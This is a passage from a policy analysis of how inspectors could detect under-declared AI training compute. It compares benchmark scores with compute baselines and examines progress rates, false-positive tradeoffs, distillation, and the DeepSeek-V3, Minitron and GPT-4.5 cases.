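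A developer who declares less than 10^25 FLOP is usually catching up to a score that others have already reached with more compute. The inspector wants to know whether an honest developer could now reach that score with the declared amount, so catch-up progress is the right kind of progress to measure for models declared as small. The estimate should include distilled models because distillation is lawful. Including them in the analysis by Ho and colleagues changed the rate only from 6× to 5×.

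Scher's analysis is explicitly about catching up. He took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and compute figures from Epoch AI's database. For each score level, he selected every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median rate at which the required compute fell, across levels, was 16× a year. An average weighted towards the levels he trusted most was 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

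As a check, MIRI's analysis compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen group. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher when allowed to reason before answering. An inspector who used the older model as the baseline would have calculated a compute factor of more than 10× for the newer one.

When Scher posted the analysis on an online forum, a commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. The commenter thought the developers of these models had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim but still found it worrying that dropping two models could change the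 average so much.

The commenter also argued that the method was unreliable because the rates for individual score levels ran from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact figure and said this was why his own range was so wide. But most of the rates were well above the 3× he had previously believed.

The commenter also objected that later models look better than they are because developers increasingly tune them to benchmarks. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. The commenter added that later models are more often reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering. Scher thought reasoning training should count as progress, as earlier changes in model design had, but allowed that the extra compute might make the comparison unfair. Their predictions were still fairly close. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one particular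 DeepSeek model would fall 20× in the year to 29 September 2026, and the commenter predicted about 13×.

The most important objection for an inspector is that Scher's rate describes the model that used the least compute at each capability level, whereas a baseline describes the typical model. The lowest compute at each level falls as more models come out, even if methods don't improve, because a larger group contains more extreme cases. With a spread of 0.63 orders of magnitude, the lowest-compute model among 10 equally capable ones typically uses about 2.8 times as much compute as the lowest among 50 (own calculation). Errors in the compute figures add to the effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200× because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

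Among the 809 models studied by Mertens and colleagues, the typical model became 7.5 times as efficient, while the least compute needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and nearly 8,000 when small developers are included. An inspector who raised the baseline by 60× a year would soon flag almost nobody. For the typical model, a rate between 3.5× and 10× a year seems more reasonable. The lower figure comes from models without reasoning training, and the upper is Ho's guess for all training.

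### Progress that depends on scale

Most of these estimates assume that better methods cut compute by the same factor at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the factor can grow with size, in experiments with older and newer model designs. Compared with an LSTM, an older design, a modern transformer needed about a sixth of the compute at 10^15 FLOP and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's summary. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000×, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, five orders of magnitude lower.

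*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as conclusive evidence against using one rate for all sizes. It is less clear whether the pattern holds for recent improvements, because most of the measured gain came from two changes that leading developers had both adopted by 2023: the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training text.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the same researchers, examined a public contest to train a small model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. Methods improved by about 1.6× a year with the data held constant, or roughly 2.2× after allowing for better data. The gains were similar at the two model sizes in the contest. Both sizes were tiny by commercial standards, so the result is weak evidence about models near 10^25 FLOP.

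If large models do benefit more, raising the baseline by the same factor for all models leaves it too low for large ones, and honest developers near the EU threshold will look more suspicious than developers of small models. To avoid this, an inspector could estimate the rate of progress using only models within about a factor of ten of the declared compute, but the estimate would be less certain because it would be based on fewer models.

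### What an old baseline does to honest developers

Suppose that honest models' compute factors have a spread of 0.63 orders of magnitude and follow a bell curve, and that an inspector flags every model above 10×. If the baseline is t years old and progress runs at g× a year, the average honest model has moved up by t × log₁₀(g) orders of magnitude since the inspector fitted it. The threshold is then

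z = (1 − t × log₁₀(g)) ÷ 0.63

standard deviations above the average honest model. The table shows the share of honest models above the threshold (own calculations).

| Progress per year | Current baseline | 3 months old | 6 months old | 1 year old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6% | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| 6× | 6% | 10% | 17% | 36% |
| 10× | 6% | 12% | 21% | 50% |
| 16× | 6% | 13% | 26% | 63% |
| 60× | 6% | 19% | 43% | 89% |

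If the baseline moves 6× a year, one that is a year old produces six times as many false positives as a current one. With the wider spread of 0.77, which includes differences between developers, the false positive rate rises from 10% with a current baseline to 21% after six months and 39% after a year.

A baseline can be out of date as soon as an inspector finishes it. If releases were evenly spaced, a curve fitted to the past two years of models without accounting for release date describes the field as it was about a year ago. Adding a date term helps, but the inspector then has to project the trend beyond the newest models in the data and may get the rate wrong.

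If the data are a year old and the inspector assumes progress of 3× a year when the true rate is 10×, about 22% of honestly declared models would exceed the threshold. Assuming 10× when the true rate is 3× would protect honest developers, with fewer than 1% of their models flagged, but it would also lower the chance of flagging a developer who used ten times the declared compute from 50% to 20% (own calculations).

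Refitting the curve every three months limits both errors, because the inspector never has to project far ahead. With a spread of 0.63, 20 new models are enough to locate the average to within a factor of about 1.4 (own calculation, one standard error). The inspector would have to use only models whose declarations there is good reason to trust, because otherwise widespread hiding would raise the baseline along with real progress.

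### When progress comes in a jump

Frequent refitting doesn't help when a new method arrives between fits. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. If reasoning training multiplied every early adopter's compute factor by ten, in line with Epoch AI's rough estimate, about half of them would exceed a 10× threshold, even if the baseline had been accurate the day before (own calculation). The share would remain 6% among other models whose developers declared their compute honestly.

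The jump took a few months to reach its full size. On Epoch AI's capability index, o1-preview scored about 6 points more than the previous month's version of GPT-4o, a gap equivalent to 4× to 5× as much compute. The full o1, released that December, scored about 12 points more than the November version of GPT-4o, equivalent to 14× to 24× as much compute (own calculations, assuming that OpenAI built both reasoning models from GPT-4o and that a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 to 11 points). With a 10× threshold and GPT-4o as the baseline, an inspector would probably have passed o1-preview and flagged the full o1.

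The trend in the best scores would have given little warning of how much reasoning models' compute factors would rise. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted at the start of September 2024 only slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. That line included the gains developers normally get from adding compute. Reasoning models stayed fairly close to it while using much less extra compute, so their compute factors rose far more than their scores suggest.

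Ho and colleagues also tested an automatic method for detecting when progress speeds up. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. When the simulated pace never changed, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On real data, it dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. An inspector could use such an alarm as a reason to refit the baseline, but not to decide which models had used a new method.

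Changing the test conditions can make the jump smaller, since about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, seems to have come from working longer on each answer. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended reasoning switched on. If an inspector could test early adopters with extended reasoning switched off, their remaining advantage would be about 3×, and about 21% of them would exceed the threshold instead of half (own calculation). But some reasoning models have no such switch.

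Otherwise, the inspector can wait for competitors. By the end of February 2025, less than six months after o1-preview, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models that scored higher on Epoch AI's index. When several developers reproduce a jump that quickly, a new method is a more likely explanation than hidden compute, unless they trained on the first model's outputs. A baseline that included the newer models would have given o1 a much smaller compute factor. In December 2024, though, an inspector had almost nothing to compare o1 with and would have had to ask OpenAI for its training records.

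## Models that stood far from the trend

Some models' distance from the baseline, unlike o1's, is hard to explain from outside. Sometimes the compute figure is the strangest thing about these models.

The table compares the scores of three models far from the trend with predictions from the regression by Mertens and colleagues. The predicted score, calculated here from the published coefficients, is what an average major developer would have got from the same compute in the same period. All scores are from MMLU-Pro and are corrected for guessing. DeepSeek-V3 appears twice because its compute can be counted in two ways.

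| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Actual score | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B (Nvidia) | 2.5 × 10^21 | 6% | 18% | 30× |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45% | 73% | 36× |
| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters | 6 × 10^25 | 68% | 73% | 2× |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 4 × 10^27 | 90% | 85% | 0.2× |

If the spread is 0.77 orders of magnitude, a factor of 30× or 36× is about two standard deviations above the baseline.

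### Models made from other models

Nvidia made its Minitron models by deleting parameters from a larger trained model (pruning) and then training the smaller model to imitate the larger one (distillation). Mertens and colleagues record 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron 4B. That is enough to train a model with 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens (own calculation), whereas Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion. The figure evidently includes the training after pruning but not the training of the larger model.

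The recorded compute omits the parent model's training, and that omission is large enough to explain the whole excess. If the parent had been only as big as Minitron 4B and had trained on 2 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 19 times the recorded compute. Adding it would cut the compute factor from 30× to about 1.5× (own calculation), and the real parent was bigger. Nvidia presents the models as pruned and distilled, which makes the excess easy to explain, but an inspector who had only the score and the compute figure would have seen a model that beat its baseline by more than almost any other.

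The study usually gives a derived model its base model's token count. This would have prevented the problem, but the study seems not to have applied the rule to Minitron 4B. Entries like this may explain much of Nvidia's developer effect of 61×, and perhaps why Nvidia's lead disappears among larger models.

Microsoft's effect falls from 60.5× to about 5× when it is compared with the average major developer (own calculation). The documented explanation is synthetic data. Epoch AI reports that generating the synthetic text for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, and describes this as a relatively extreme case. Even if Microsoft's total for Phi-4 left out all of this compute, adding it would raise the total by at most a third (own calculation), so it explains little of the effect. The text was useful because a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote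 it, and nobody counts GPT-4o's training compute in Phi-4's total.

### What DeepSeek declared

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold (own calculation).

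DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip would have to run at about a third of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, or a sixth of its top speed for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work (own calculation, assuming the H800 is as fast as the H100). The declared hours were therefore enough for the declared training, but a developer who understated the tokens and the hours together would also pass this check.

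The usual formula for training compute counts only active parameters, which gives V3 a compute factor of 36×, at the edge of the normal range. Mertens and colleagues record 10^25.8 FLOP for V3, which matches a calculation with all 671 billion parameters. That figure is too high, and it lowers V3's compute factor to 2×, well inside the normal range.

The same correction affects two of the regression results. DeepSeek's developer effect of 2.3×, the lowest among the major developers, is probably too low. V3 also used only about 4 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, rather than 80 times, so extra compute accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds between the two models, rather than 1.5 (own calculation). The finding that compute drives most progress at the frontier therefore depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute is a guess.

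V3 also stands well above the trend in a simpler comparison, though by a smaller margin. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored higher on MMLU-Pro than every other open model, including Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier and trained with almost 12 times as much compute. If the baseline rises by 4× to 10× a year, five months of progress explain a factor of about 2 or 2.5, which leaves V3 ahead by 4× to 7× (own calculation). Some of that lead may be due to Llama 3.1 405B being inefficient.

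### Hidden chips, distillation or the ordinary trend

Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, writes that the $5.6 million figure made DeepSeek "a global story". When DeepSeek followed V3 with the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many people thought the figure was implausibly low. Some suspected that DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted, and others suspected that it had trained its models on the outputs of American models.

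Dario Amodei argued that V3 needed neither explanation. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published about a week after R1, he took DeepSeek's account of its training at face value and took no position on distillation. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by about 4× a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, by about 2× on the scaling curve, an estimate he thought generous to DeepSeek. He multiplied the two factors and expected a model like V3 to cost about 8 times less than Sonnet on the usual trend.

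Assuming V3 cost $5.6 million, it was exactly on this trend if Sonnet cost $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper and slightly behind the trend (own calculations). Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, but concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

He repeated reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, but warned that they might be wrong. He pointed out that every AI company owns far more chips than it uses for its best-known model, because it also needs chips for research and other models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of the reported number (own calculation). With 50,000 chips, DeepSeek could have trained something much larger, but having them would not be evidence that V3's declaration was false.

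Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, so he had reasons to play down what DeepSeek had achieved. His two main numbers are guesses. He also compared costs in dollars, while an inspector compares operations. DeepSeek saved money with 8-bit arithmetic and faster communication between chips, which make each operation cheaper but can't raise a compute factor, because they don't reduce the number of operations a model needs. Mixture of experts and better data can raise it, because they get more ability out of each operation.

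Amodei's argument is compatible with a compute factor of 36×, because the two comparisons use different baselines. He compared V3 with the best closed models, whose developers published neither their methods nor their compute. The regression compares V3 with models from an average major developer, and relies on outsiders' estimates of compute for closed models. An inspector who had only Meta's published figures would probably have opened an inquiry into V3, while one with accurate confidential declarations from Anthropic and OpenAI might have found it unremarkable.

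### What has come out about DeepSeek since

Amodei thought R1 had probably been very cheap to make once V3 existed, and DeepSeek's figures support him. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero, an experimental version, took 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the figure for V3 (own calculation). This is well below the 20% that Erben and colleagues reported.

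R1 also shows how wrong a compute estimate based on a single mathematics test can be. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to 71%. If AIME scores rose with compute in the same way as MMLU-Pro scores, that gain would require about 8,000 times as much compute. An inspector who relied on this figure would have concluded that DeepSeek had carried out a training run several times larger than the estimate for GPT-4.5 (own calculations).

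DeepSeek also distilled one of its own models. According to the V3 technical report, DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason late in V3's training. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, and the published total does not include training the R1-series model.

The US government now says that DeepSeek distilled American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including V3 and R1. They call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the real cost of those data.

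The dates in the advisory don't fit the original V3 and R1 very well. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight came out after R1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't released until September 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the originals, but the list doesn't show which DeepSeek version each one helped train.

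The agencies also don't offer a different compute figure for V3's training run. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they used DeepSeek's own numbers against it and presented no independent accounting of the cost. If DeepSeek did use American models for the original V3, its declared total probably omits the compute those models used to write the training data. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek hid part of its own training run.

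### GPT-4.5 and models below the trend

GPT-4.5, by contrast, fell below its baseline. Its compute figure is an outside estimate, so the simplest explanation is that the estimate is too high.

If the estimate is right, OpenAI gained unusually little capability from a very large training run. Data and settings that worked well in small experiments can work badly at a size nobody has tried. Amodei mentions that companies sometimes need more than one attempt to get a large model right. When a run costs this much, a developer may well release a disappointing model instead of starting again.

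Errors in the test may also place a model far from the trend. If 5% of MMLU-Pro's questions had wrong answers in the answer key, even a perfect model would score only about 95%. Correcting for that would raise GPT-4.5's compute factor from 0.2× to about 0.7× (own calculation, leaving the rest of the regression unchanged).

A low score alone gives an inspector no reason to investigate, but a dishonest developer could under-declare the compute used in an inefficient run without raising suspicion. If OpenAI had declared only a quarter of the estimated compute for GPT-4.5, the model would have scored almost exactly what the baseline predicts for that amount (own calculation), and no threshold above 1× would have flagged it.

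### The evidence behind the 2026 distillation accusations

American companies made their accusations several months before the advisory. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks the same month, and Lawfare cites Google's example of an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini.

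The White House followed in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. His claim comes closest to the reasoning behind a test for undeclared training, but he presented high ability at low cost as a result of distillation, not as the evidence for it.

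The advisory of 8 September 2026 names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Its evidence, too, is about accounts and traffic, and doesn't involve comparing a model's scores with its training compute. SecureWorld describes groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies also describe resellers that hid the origin of requests, and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers. They advise American companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest.

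China rejected the accusations. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry urging the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

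Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the most disputed of these models. The agencies write that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation three weeks later. US officials had already made the claim about Kimi K3 by July, but researchers objected that month that the officials had shown no evidence, and some credited Moonshot's technical innovations instead (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Benchmark scores could not have shown which explanation was right, because a clever design and training on a strong model's outputs both raise a model's compute factor.

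Account records can help separate those explanations, but an inspector would have to request them from the companies that sell access to the teacher. They also cover only some teachers. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and a developer who runs such a model on its own chips leaves no record with anyone else.

Under an agreement that limits only compute, the American accusations would help the accused. A developer whose model scores far above the baseline could reply that it had distilled a competitor's model. The developer would be admitting that it broke the competitor's terms of use, but it would have a lawful explanation for its compute factor.

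### When flagging a distilled model is an error

Developers routinely distil models. Anthropic describes distillation as the normal way to make smaller and cheaper versions of a model, and Epoch AI reports that Meta trained the small and medium Llama 4 models with the help of a larger model, Behemoth. Inspectors should therefore expect to flag many distilled models, and they need to know whether each flag is a mistake.

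Epoch AI divides the compute behind a distilled model into three parts: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to generate the student's training data. Running the teacher usually takes the least. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted had 2,000 tokens, and Claude used 400 billion parameters on each token, generating them took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for DeepSeek-V3 (own calculation). Both the token and parameter numbers are guesses, since Anthropic publishes neither. Nearly all the compute that a distilled model's total leaves out went into training the teacher.

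Whether leaving out the teacher's compute is a violation depends on the rules. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP training a student on examples written by a teacher. Training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and writing the examples took another 5 × 10^23. The developer declares only the student's training, but the student scores like a typical model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the compute factor is 10×. The table shows how three possible rules would treat that declaration (own calculations).

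| What the developer must declare | Correct total (FLOP) | Compute factor with the correct total | Flagging the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 5 × 10^24 | 10× | A false positive |
| The student's training and the writing of the examples | 5.5 × 10^24 | 9× | Technically right, for a very small omission |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 5.55 × 10^25 | 0.9× | Right |

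The EU's guidelines follow the middle rule unless the examples are publicly accessible. In this case the developer left out 9% of what it had to declare, which is within the 30% margin the EU allows for estimates and far too little to explain a compute factor of 10×. The inspector would have found only a minor omission, so for practical purposes the flag would be a false positive. In the EU, then, a large compute factor in a distilled model usually has an innocent explanation, even though the declaration leaves out a great deal of compute that contributed to the model.

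Flagging a student model can point to a real violation if its developer trained the teacher in secret. The flag would then not be a false positive, even if the student was declared accurately, because the developer failed to declare the teacher as required. If a different company trained the undeclared teacher, the student's developer did nothing wrong, and the flag would count as an error even though it pointed towards a violation.

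A rule that counted the teacher's training would remove most of this ambiguity, because a distilled model whose compute was declared honestly would lie close to the baseline. But the rule would be hard to apply. Moonshot can't know how much compute Anthropic used to train Claude Fable 5, so it couldn't declare the right total. A small company that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand answers from a leading system might have to declare more than 10^25 FLOP. If ten developers used the same teacher, its training would be included in all ten totals. And some ordinary training text now comes from language models, so a developer might have teachers it doesn't know about.

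A less demanding rule would require developers to name the models whose outputs they used and the approximate number of tokens from each. An inspector could then compare distilled models with each other and ask the teacher's developer for account records when a declaration seemed doubtful. But a developer that obtained its data through fraudulent accounts would have a strong reason not to name the teacher.

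## How many past models each threshold would have flagged, and what it would have missed

In the earlier example, a developer declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that scored as if it had been trained with three times as much. A gap that large is not very unusual. Among the models that major companies released between late 2022 and early 2025, about one in five would have exceeded a 3× threshold even if every company had declared its compute accurately. A 10× threshold would have flagged only about one in eighteen, but it would have missed half of any models whose developers had hidden nine tenths of the training (own calculations).

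### From the 41× gap to a number of flagged models

These figures come from the 41× gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles of major developers' models, after accounting for compute, release period and developer. On a logarithmic scale, 41× is 1.61 orders of magnitude. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, the two percentiles are 2.563 standard deviations apart, so

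spread = log₁₀(41) ÷ 2.563 ≈ 0.63 orders of magnitude

A threshold of T is then log₁₀(T) ÷ 0.63 standard deviations above the average honestly declared model. A 10× threshold is 1.59 standard deviations above it, and 5.6% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The table applies the same calculation to other thresholds, assuming a current baseline and accurate declarations (own calculations).

| Threshold | Share flagged, MMLU-Pro | Number of the 122 models | Share flagged, MATH Level 5 |
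|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 22% | 27 | 30% |
| 6.4× | 10% | 12 | 18% |
| 10× | 5.6% | 7 | 13% |
| 30× | 0.9% | 1 | 5% |
| 100× | under 0.1% | 0 | 1.2% |

These are expected numbers. Mertens and colleagues published their data, so a regulator could count the actual models instead.

The 6.4× row doesn't require a bell curve, only that models are as likely to be a given factor above the baseline as below it. The 90th percentile is 41× the 10th, so under that symmetry it lies at the square root of 41, or 6.4×, above the baseline, and one model in ten exceeds it. The same symmetry guarantees that a 3× threshold flags at least a tenth of honest models and a 10× threshold at most a tenth. If the distribution is lopsided, those limits are no longer guaranteed. For example, if the 90th percentile were at 10× the baseline and the 10th at about a quarter of it, the gap would still be 41×, but a 10× threshold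 would flag 10% of honest models instead of 5.6%.

The last column uses the 186× gap on MATH Level 5, which gives a spread of 0.89. An inspector using that test would need a threshold of about 26× to flag as few honest models as a 10× threshold does on MMLU-Pro. To flag 5% of honest models, the inspector would need a threshold of about 29×, compared with 11× on MMLU-Pro (own calculations).

### What each threshold would miss

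If a developer declares only a tenth of a model's training compute, the model's expected compute factor rises from 1× to 10×. The actual factor still varies by the usual spread, because the model may be better or worse made than average. The inspector flags it if

log₁₀(hidden multiple) + the model's own deviation > log₁₀(threshold)

The table gives the probability of that, which I calculated using a spread of 0.63. "Hidden 10×" means the true compute was ten times the declared amount.

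| Threshold | Nothing hidden | Hidden 2× | Hidden 3× | Hidden 10× | Hidden 30× | Hidden 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 22% | 39% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 10× | 5.6% | 13% | 20% | 50% | 78% | 94% |
| 30× | 0.9% | 3% | 6% | 22% | 50% | 80% |
| 100× | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6% | 20% | 50% |

The test is weakest for models slightly above a regulatory threshold, where developers have the most obvious reason to cheat. A developer who trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has to hide only half of that compute to get under the EU threshold, and a 10× threshold for suspicion would flag the model 13% of the time.

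Changing the threshold can reduce false positives or missed under-declarations, but not both. Under-declaring compute by 10× moves a model up by 1.59 standard deviations, so correctly declared and under-declared models overlap heavily. Raising the threshold from 10× to 30× cuts the expected number of false positives among 122 correctly declared models from seven to one, but it also cuts the chance of catching a 10× under-declaration from 50% to 22%. Lowering it from 10× to 3× raises that chance to 80%, but also raises the expected number of false positives to 27.

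The detection probabilities may be too high because they assume hidden training is as efficient as declared training. If secrecy wasted half of the total compute, a model with 10× hidden would score like one with 5× hidden, and a 10× threshold would catch it 32% of the time instead of 50% (own calculation).

They also assume that the developer decides what to declare before knowing how good the model is. A developer who can test the finished model first can choose a figure that keeps the compute factor below any published threshold. The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission helps prevent this, since a figure filed during training is harder to fit to the final score.

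### What a narrower spread would gain

An inspector can reduce both false alarms and missed cases only by narrowing the spread in measured capability among honestly declared models. The next table varies only this spread and keeps the share of honestly declared models flagged at 5% (own calculations).

| Spread | Threshold | Catches hidden 3× | Catches hidden 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 18× | 15% | 36% |
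| 0.63 | 11× | 19% | 48% |
| 0.48 | 6× | 26% | 67% |
| 0.39 | 4.4× | 34% | 82% |
| 0.27 | 2.8× | 55% | 98% |

The first row includes differences between developers. The 0.48 comes from the earlier illustration of averaging eight benchmarks. The last two rows assume that giving every model the same fine-tuning, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would shrink the 0.63 by as much as it seems to have shrunk the spread on GSM8K and MMLU. This assumption is optimistic, because their models had not been through post-training and the fine-tuning worked less well on MMLU-Pro.

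Small violations are hard to catch even in the last row. To catch a 3× under-declaration four times out of five while flagging 5% of honest models, an inspector would need a spread of no more than about 0.19 orders of magnitude, and 0.12 for a 2× under-declaration (own calculations). The EU allows declared compute to be wrong by 30%, which alone is about 0.11 orders of magnitude.

### If extreme models are more common than a bell curve implies

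The 41× gap covers the middle 80% of models. Judging a high threshold requires knowing how often a model lands 30× or 100× above the baseline, and the gap gives little information about that.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the deviations in their capability data followed a normal distribution, which gives some indirect evidence on the shape. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant departure from normality, but three other tests (Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera) rejected it. Ho and colleagues describe the deviations as approximately normal and treat the assumption as a limitation. Their data are capability scores, not compute factors, so the result is only a reason for caution about assuming that compute factors are normally distributed.

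*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers thousands of open-weight models. One fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version of the same model scored 8%. If those scores rose with compute as MMLU-Pro scores do, the gap would be equivalent to using about 1,000 times as much compute. A bell curve with a spread of 0.63 would produce a model that far above the baseline about once in a million models (own calculations).

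Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They note that several groups usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated spike may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked questions. The model's name includes "Benchmaxx", which suggests overfitting. An inspector could rule out most such cases by retesting the model on unpublished questions.

If we replace the bell curve with a distribution that has the same 41× gap but more extreme values (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the share of honest models flagged at a 10× threshold rises only slightly, from 5.6% to 6.8%. At 30× it rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, and at 100× from almost none to 1.3%. Flagging only 1% of honest models would require a threshold of about 170×, compared with 29× under the bell curve (own calculations). Raising the threshold far above 10× may therefore protect honest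 developers much less than the first table indicates.

### If compute matters less at large scale

The spread of 0.63 orders of magnitude depends on the slope used to convert scores into compute. Scores have a standard deviation of about 0.50 in log-odds, which is divided by a slope of 0.789. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.467 for the larger half of major developers' models. With that slope, the spread is 1.06 orders of magnitude, and a 10× threshold flags 17% of honest models. Across the 95% range for the main slope of 0.789, the same threshold flags from about 1% to 20% of honest models (own calculations).

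An inspector can avoid this uncertainty about false positives by setting the threshold in log-odds. A threshold of 0.79 above the baseline flags 5.6% of honest models whatever the slope, provided the variation in scores stays the same.

The uncertainty then affects the detection probability instead. With a slope of 0.467, ten times the compute raises a model's log-odds by less than one standard deviation, so the inspector catches a 10× under-declaration 26% of the time instead of 50%. For smaller models, the slope is 1.096 and the chance is 73% (own calculations), so the test probably works best on the models that regulators worry about least.

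Mertens and colleagues do not report the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles separately for large models. If scores vary less among large models than among small ones, the test would do better on large models than these figures suggest.

### Efficient and inefficient developers

A test for undeclared training has to account for lasting differences between developers, which the 41× gap excludes. With the wider spread of 0.77, which includes them, a 3× threshold would flag about 33 of the 122 models, a 10× threshold about 12, and a 30× threshold about 3 (own calculations).

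The errors would also be uneven across companies. The table applies a 10× threshold to four companies, using their developer effects relative to the average major developer (own calculations).

| Developer | Honest model flagged | Model with 10× hidden flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 32% | 87% |
| 01.AI | 13% | 68% |
| Google | 2% | 33% |
| Meta | 1% | 27% |

The developer effects are uncertain, and uncounted compute in teacher models may explain part of Microsoft's. But among any developers that differed this much, the efficient ones would face repeated inquiries and the inefficient ones could hide a lot of compute. Once an inquiry had confirmed one of a developer's declarations, the inspector could compare that developer's later models with the confirmed one. This would remove much of the unfairness without building hidden compute into the baseline.

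The ten developers are also a selected group. Mertens and colleagues chose seven because they had more than three models in the data and at least one that scored above 30% on MMLU-Pro after the correction for guessing. They added OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because their models are well known and perform well. Companies that never made a strong model are missing, so the measured spread may be too narrow to apply to a newcomer.

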